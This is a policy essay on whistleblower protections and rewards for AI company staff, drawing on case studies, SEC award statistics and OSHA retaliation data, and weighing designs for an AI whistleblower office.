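Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter from Casar and his colleagues, which cites The New York Times, the executives answered that quick testing was necessary to meet the release schedule. OpenAI had not mentioned those warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

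The two employees seem to have been right. On the same day as the second letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitoring system flagged the break-in more than 30 hours in advance. A system built after an incident will naturally do well at detecting it, so the actual warning might have been shorter. But better monitoring could plausibly have prevented the break-in, and the public would then probably never have learned that anyone had asked for better monitoring.

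Public cases are a poor guide to how often companies punish people for raising concerns. In a hypothetical company, 100 employees each report a different serious problem in one year. Managers fix 60 of the problems, ignore 35, and dismiss the five employees who reported the rest. If three of those five go to the press, newspaper readers learn of three reports, all of which ended in dismissal. They don't learn that 95 of the 100 employees kept their jobs, or that managers ignored 35 of the problems.

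Other employees never report their concerns. If another 50 employees noticed a problem but kept quiet because they had seen colleagues walked out of the building, even the company's own records would not include them. A company could truthfully announce that it had received fewer complaints than the year before, even if the only reason was that its staff had become more afraid.

All five dismissals described here happened at OpenAI. OpenAI may treat its critics worse than its competitors do, but it also gets more press attention than most of them, and former employees of other companies may have left quietly or agreed to say nothing. Meta, for example, was still enforcing a nine-year-old agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams, and the public learned of it only because she wrote a book.

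## Do whistleblower protections and rewards bring dangers to light?

Evidence from other industries suggests that employees expose a good deal of wrongdoing, and more when the law entitles them to a reward. Laws against retaliation have a weaker record. Very few workers who complain to the US Labor Department win, though about a quarter get a settlement. Most of this evidence concerns misconduct that had already begun, so it is an uncertain guide to what AI staff will do when they fear a disaster that may never happen.

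### Thirty people who spoke

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews and press reports to record 58 facts about each case, including what the person reported, to whom, why, and what happened next. They gave a range where the evidence was unclear, so "57–67% suffered retaliation" means that 17 people did and another three may have.

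At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third had a grudge as well. Money played a part in 27% of cases, though only four people used a legal process that could have paid them. Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, is the only one who may have acted for money alone.

Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30% of the whistleblowers, and at least four people received death threats. Speaking up damaged the careers of 43–57% of the whistleblowers and helped the careers of 17–30%. Half first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. An employee whose manager fixes the problem at once rarely becomes a notable whistleblower, so these figures don't show that internal channels usually fail.

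Only four people sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it. Beri and Baker attribute the low number to stress and to how they found their cases, since a named person makes a better news story.

The same bias probably inflates the retaliation figure, because a dismissal also makes a better story. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, finding that 17 of 30 people suffered retaliation would fit a true rate from about 39% to 73%. The larger problem is that the sample includes only people who spoke up. At least 43% of them feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anybody would act on their report. Such fears are probably more common among people who stayed silent, but a study of whistleblowers can't measure that.

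A smaller study suggests that fame alone does not explain the finding about motives. Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had reported fraud by drug companies and who most often gave integrity, justice and altruism as their reasons. All of them had brought lawsuits that could have earned them a share of the money recovered. Half had stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

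### What rewards change

The best-known evidence on rewards comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a 2010 paper by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They identified who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. By their main count, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

People who report fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf under the False Claims Act and receive a share of the money recovered, usually 15–30%. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees can often expect a reward for reporting fraud. In the study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries.

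This was not an experiment, and healthcare differs in other ways. For example, more employees may be able to see false billing than a false entry in a company's accounts. But the gap is large, and laboratory experiments support the same conclusion. According to Beri and Baker, a 2023 review by Wallmeier found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The experiments had conflicting results on whether money also weakens people's moral reasons for reporting.

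Dyck and his co-authors could study only frauds that somebody exposed. In a later paper, they estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds are never exposed, so even a system that pays whistleblowers well may miss many of them.

The SEC runs the largest reward programme for employees of listed companies. Someone who volunteers original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10–30% of the money the agency collects. The totals vary a lot from year to year:

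| Fiscal year, ending in September | People or awards paid | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Those for 2026 come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* by Smoak (2026), who still considers the agency stingier than it used to be. Smoak's law firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in larger awards. The CFTC, which regulates derivatives markets, runs a similar programme. In November 2026 it awarded more than $11 million to 14 people, according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026).

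Most people who send a tip to the SEC never receive an award. The agency received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, but two individuals sent roughly 12,000 of them. Excluding those, it paid about one person for every 300 tips. This ratio is rough because awards are usually for tips from earlier years, and an insider with documents has much better odds than an outsider who only suspects wrongdoing.

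Payment is also hard to predict. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reports that the agency had paid 25 people by 10 August, so about 40 of the year's 65 awards came in the last seven weeks. An employee deciding whether to risk her job can't count on money that may arrive years later or not at all. In one 2025 case, the SEC agreed that a whistleblower had saved its staff considerable time but paid nothing, because it had not yet collected any money from the wrongdoer.

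### How retaliation complaints end

OSHA, the part of the Labor Department that investigates retaliation, closed 3,649 complaints in fiscal 2023. It found for the worker in 23 of them, or 0.6%. Another 868 (24%) ended in a settlement, 2,154 (59%) in dismissal and 562 (15%) in withdrawal. In the remaining 42, the worker took the case to court before the department decided it.

Complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which now covers Anthropic's staff, did slightly worse. OSHA closed 803 of them from 2018 to 2023. Workers won nine and settled 156, so about one in five complaints ended in a win or a settlement. The rate was almost the same for airline workers, who won 13 of 484 complaints and settled 81. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have AI employees use the same complaint procedure as airline workers.

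These numbers make the system look worse than it probably is. Some complaints arrive late or concern reports that no statute covers. Employers tend to settle the cases they expect to lose, which leaves few for workers to win, and some workers succeed later on appeal or in court. A law against retaliation can also prevent a firing, if a manager consults a lawyer first and decides not to go ahead, but complaint data can't show how often that happens. However, the published figures also don't show how much workers received in settlements, and a worker may accept a small sum because she can't afford to wait.

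The wait may get longer. Conn Maciel Carey LLP's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* reports that full-time staff handling these complaints fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while new complaints rose to 3,352, an increase from 22 to about 29 per employee. The Department of Labor has also proposed moving 38 of the staff to a new office, which would handle every retaliation law except the one on workplace safety. Complaints under a new AI law would presumably go there too.

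### Three designs and what each is worth

A ban on retaliation reduces what an employee loses by reporting and gives her employer a reason not to punish her. It doesn't reward her for reporting, and it usually helps only after she has lost her job.

A reward gives a whistleblower a positive reason to report, to collect good evidence and to come forward before a colleague does, since the SEC pays only for original information. But the reward depends on a regulator finding a violation, imposing a large enough fine and collecting it.

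The third design is a confidential adviser or a dedicated office. Beri and Baker propose an AI whistleblower office that would take anonymous reports through a lawyer or a secure website, and would have enough staff and money to process them. Critics of the SEC's programme say it has only 30–50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips. The new office could also include advisers who tell a worried employee whether she has reasonable cause to think her company has broken a rule. Margaret Mitchell asked the Senate for something similar when she described having nobody to consult. The advisers would work best if the law kept employees' questions separate from any investigation, since an employee may not ask if asking could start an inquiry she can't stop.

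The value of each design to an employee depends on her circumstances. Suppose a researcher would forfeit $2 million in unvested equity if her employer fired her, and reporting a problem carries a 25% chance of dismissal, the middle of Beri and Baker's range. Her expected loss from reporting is $500,000, not counting her salary.

Now suppose a law against retaliation gives her a 20% chance of recovering the full $2 million after a dismissal. About 20% of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints end in a win or a settlement, though most settlements probably pay less than the full loss. The law would then be worth $100,000 to her. A reward would be worth the same if there were a 5% chance that her report led to a $10 million fine and she received a fifth of it. If an adviser cut the risk of dismissal to 10%, mainly by helping her report anonymously, the advice would be worth $300,000. This is the least certain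 of the three figures because nobody has measured what such advice achieves.

| Design | Expected loss if the company broke a law | Expected loss if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Protection from retaliation | $400,000 | $500,000, or $400,000 if the law covers lawful dangers |
| Reward | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Adviser or office | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| All three | $60,000 | $200,000, or $160,000 if the law covers lawful dangers |

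A reward alone could cover her whole loss only if it were very large. With a 5% chance of success, she would need to expect an award of $10 million, which is a fifth of a $50 million fine and about four times the SEC's average award in 2026. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, and a single fine of that size would earn her nothing under the SEC's rules, which require sanctions of more than $1 million.

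But a programme may not need to make reporting profitable. Most of the people Beri and Baker studied had moral reasons to speak and often suffered heavily for it. If the researcher cares enough about the danger to give up $60,000 but not $500,000, the three designs together would lead her to report without leaving her any richer.

### Reports that are mistaken or malicious

Rewards attract bad reports as well as good ones. The SEC's experience with its two most prolific tipsters suggests that volume is manageable, since an office can learn to recognise people who send thousands of tips. The agency can also permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. Dyck and his co-authors found no sign that rewards in healthcare had led to more frivolous lawsuits.

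False reports do more harm when a regulator believes them. Beri and Baker cite the economist Yehonatan Givati's argument that if false reports often succeed, a company can expect a fine whether or not it obeys the rules, so it has less reason to obey them.

Suppose an AI office receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 are true. If it upholds 16 of the true reports and 2% of the false ones, it will penalise about 20 innocent companies or teams and 16 guilty ones. The office therefore has to look for further evidence before it imposes a fine. It can often find such evidence at an AI company. If an employee says that a required test never took place, for example, the office can ask for the logs. A claim that the test was too easy is much harder to check, because the office needs staff who could have designed a better one.

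Beri and Baker's results suggest that it would be a mistake for legislators to screen out people with bad motives. At least a third of the whistleblowers in their sample had a grudge, and the sample was meant to contain only successful reports. Under a test of reasonable belief, like the one in the federal AI bill, protection depends on the employee's grounds for her belief, whatever she feels about her boss.

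When rewards are a percentage of the fine, an employee may gain by waiting, because the fine usually grows as the misconduct continues. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, which it did eight times in fiscal 2025. It also reduces them for people who took part in the misconduct or profited from it, which it did four times that year. It can pay more to employees who first reported through their company's internal system, which gives the company a chance to fix the problem early.

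### Leaks and closed doors

An office that receives reports about AI models will collect some dangerous technical details, and spies could try to steal them. Rewards increase this risk because an employee who hopes to prove a large violation has a reason to copy more files than she needs.

Beri and Baker want the office to have strong computer security, mainly to keep whistleblowers' names secret, but this would also protect technical secrets. The office could further reduce the risk of leaking those secrets by asking whistleblowers for a short description first, then sending its own inspectors to read the sensitive files at the company. That works only if the company can't destroy the files before the inspectors arrive, so the office would need the power to order the company to preserve them.

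Companies may also respond by telling safety staff less, as Joshua Achiam predicted when he criticised the "Right to Warn" letter. Data on past whistleblowers suggest that this could reduce reporting. At least 90% of the people Beri and Baker studied understood the general scope of the wrongdoing they reported, and about four-fifths of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. If a company divides a project so that few people below the top understand all of it, it will have fewer potential whistleblowers, but also fewer people able to notice a danger and fix it.

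One safeguard is to limit who can earn a reward. Beri and Baker suggest that people such as auditors, who already have good reasons to find problems, might not need the same payments as others. Extending that limit to a company's own safety testers could help them keep their colleagues' trust, since nobody would suspect them of attending a meeting to earn a reward. Testers would still need full protection from retaliation. A regulator could also require companies to give named safety staff access to all test results, and treat it as retaliation if a company cuts off that access after a report.

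Beri and Baker also warn that suddenly introducing a very generous programme might give AI companies a political excuse to resist outside audits. They suggest starting with a few laws and adding others gradually.

### Harm that has not happened yet

In 80% of the cases Beri and Baker collected, the wrongdoing was a continuing practice rather than a single event. Investigators therefore usually had something to look into, and often someone had already been harmed. The most famous cases in technology are similar. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes how Christopher Wylie risked being sued for breaking non-disclosure agreements when he revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already harvested data from about 50 million Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed.

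One case in the sample is much closer to what AI staff fear. David Lochridge worked for OceanGate, which built a submersible to take tourists to the wreck of the Titanic. In 2018 he warned his managers that the craft was unsafe, and the company fired him. He complained to OSHA, OceanGate sued him, and the two sides settled within the year. The submersible imploded in 2023 with five people on board. Lochridge told a US Coast Guard hearing in 2024 that the deaths might have been prevented if OSHA had investigated his concerns.

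He had specific technical evidence, he took it to a government agency, and a federal law protected him from retaliation. But the agency's main job was to decide whether he had been treated unfairly, and nobody with the right expertise and authority stopped the dives. An AI researcher could easily be in the same position. Protecting her job would do little to prevent a disaster if the Labor Department spent a year examining her dismissal while the company kept using the model she had warned about. This is the strongest argument for an office with technical staff that must investigate the danger separately from any dispute about the employee.

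Rewards set as a percentage of fines are poorly suited to warnings about harm that hasn't happened yet. If a researcher's report persuades a company to delay a dangerous model and nobody is hurt, there may be no violation, fine or payment. She could receive a much larger reward by waiting until the model has caused a billion dollars of damage, when the fine could be enormous but her report would be too late to prevent the harm.

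Clear rules would solve part of this problem, because a company can break a rule long before anybody gets hurt. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that companies should need a regulator's approval before they train very large models, and again before they release them. It lists unapproved use of a model inside the company among the main difficulties in enforcing this system, and recommends stronger whistleblower protections. An employee could report such use without predicting a catastrophe, and a fine could pay for her reward. Beri and Baker see a similar role for whistleblowers in catching people who smuggle AI chips to China, which already breaks US export rules.

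Rewards for reporting lawful dangers would need another source of money. The SEC pays its awards from a fund that held $318.5 million in September 2025, but that money comes from penalties paid by people who broke the law. The whole agency obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, according to the SEC (2026), but an AI regulator overseeing a handful of companies might go years without imposing a fine. Congress could instead set aside a fixed sum, or charge the companies a fee, and pay employees whose warnings the office's experts judged important. The experts would have to judge this without knowing what would have happened if the employee had said nothing.

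Even a generous fund couldn't match what some AI staff stand to lose. Givati's work implies that the reward should rise with what the whistleblower stands to lose, and Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than the SEC's 10–30% unless the fines are very large. But when Anthropic listed its shares, its employees held an average of about $44 million each, about 18 times the SEC's average award that year. An office could more realistically promise to replace a dismissed employee's salary and pay her lawyer while her case continues. That might be enough for a junior researcher with rent to pay and equity she can't yet sell.
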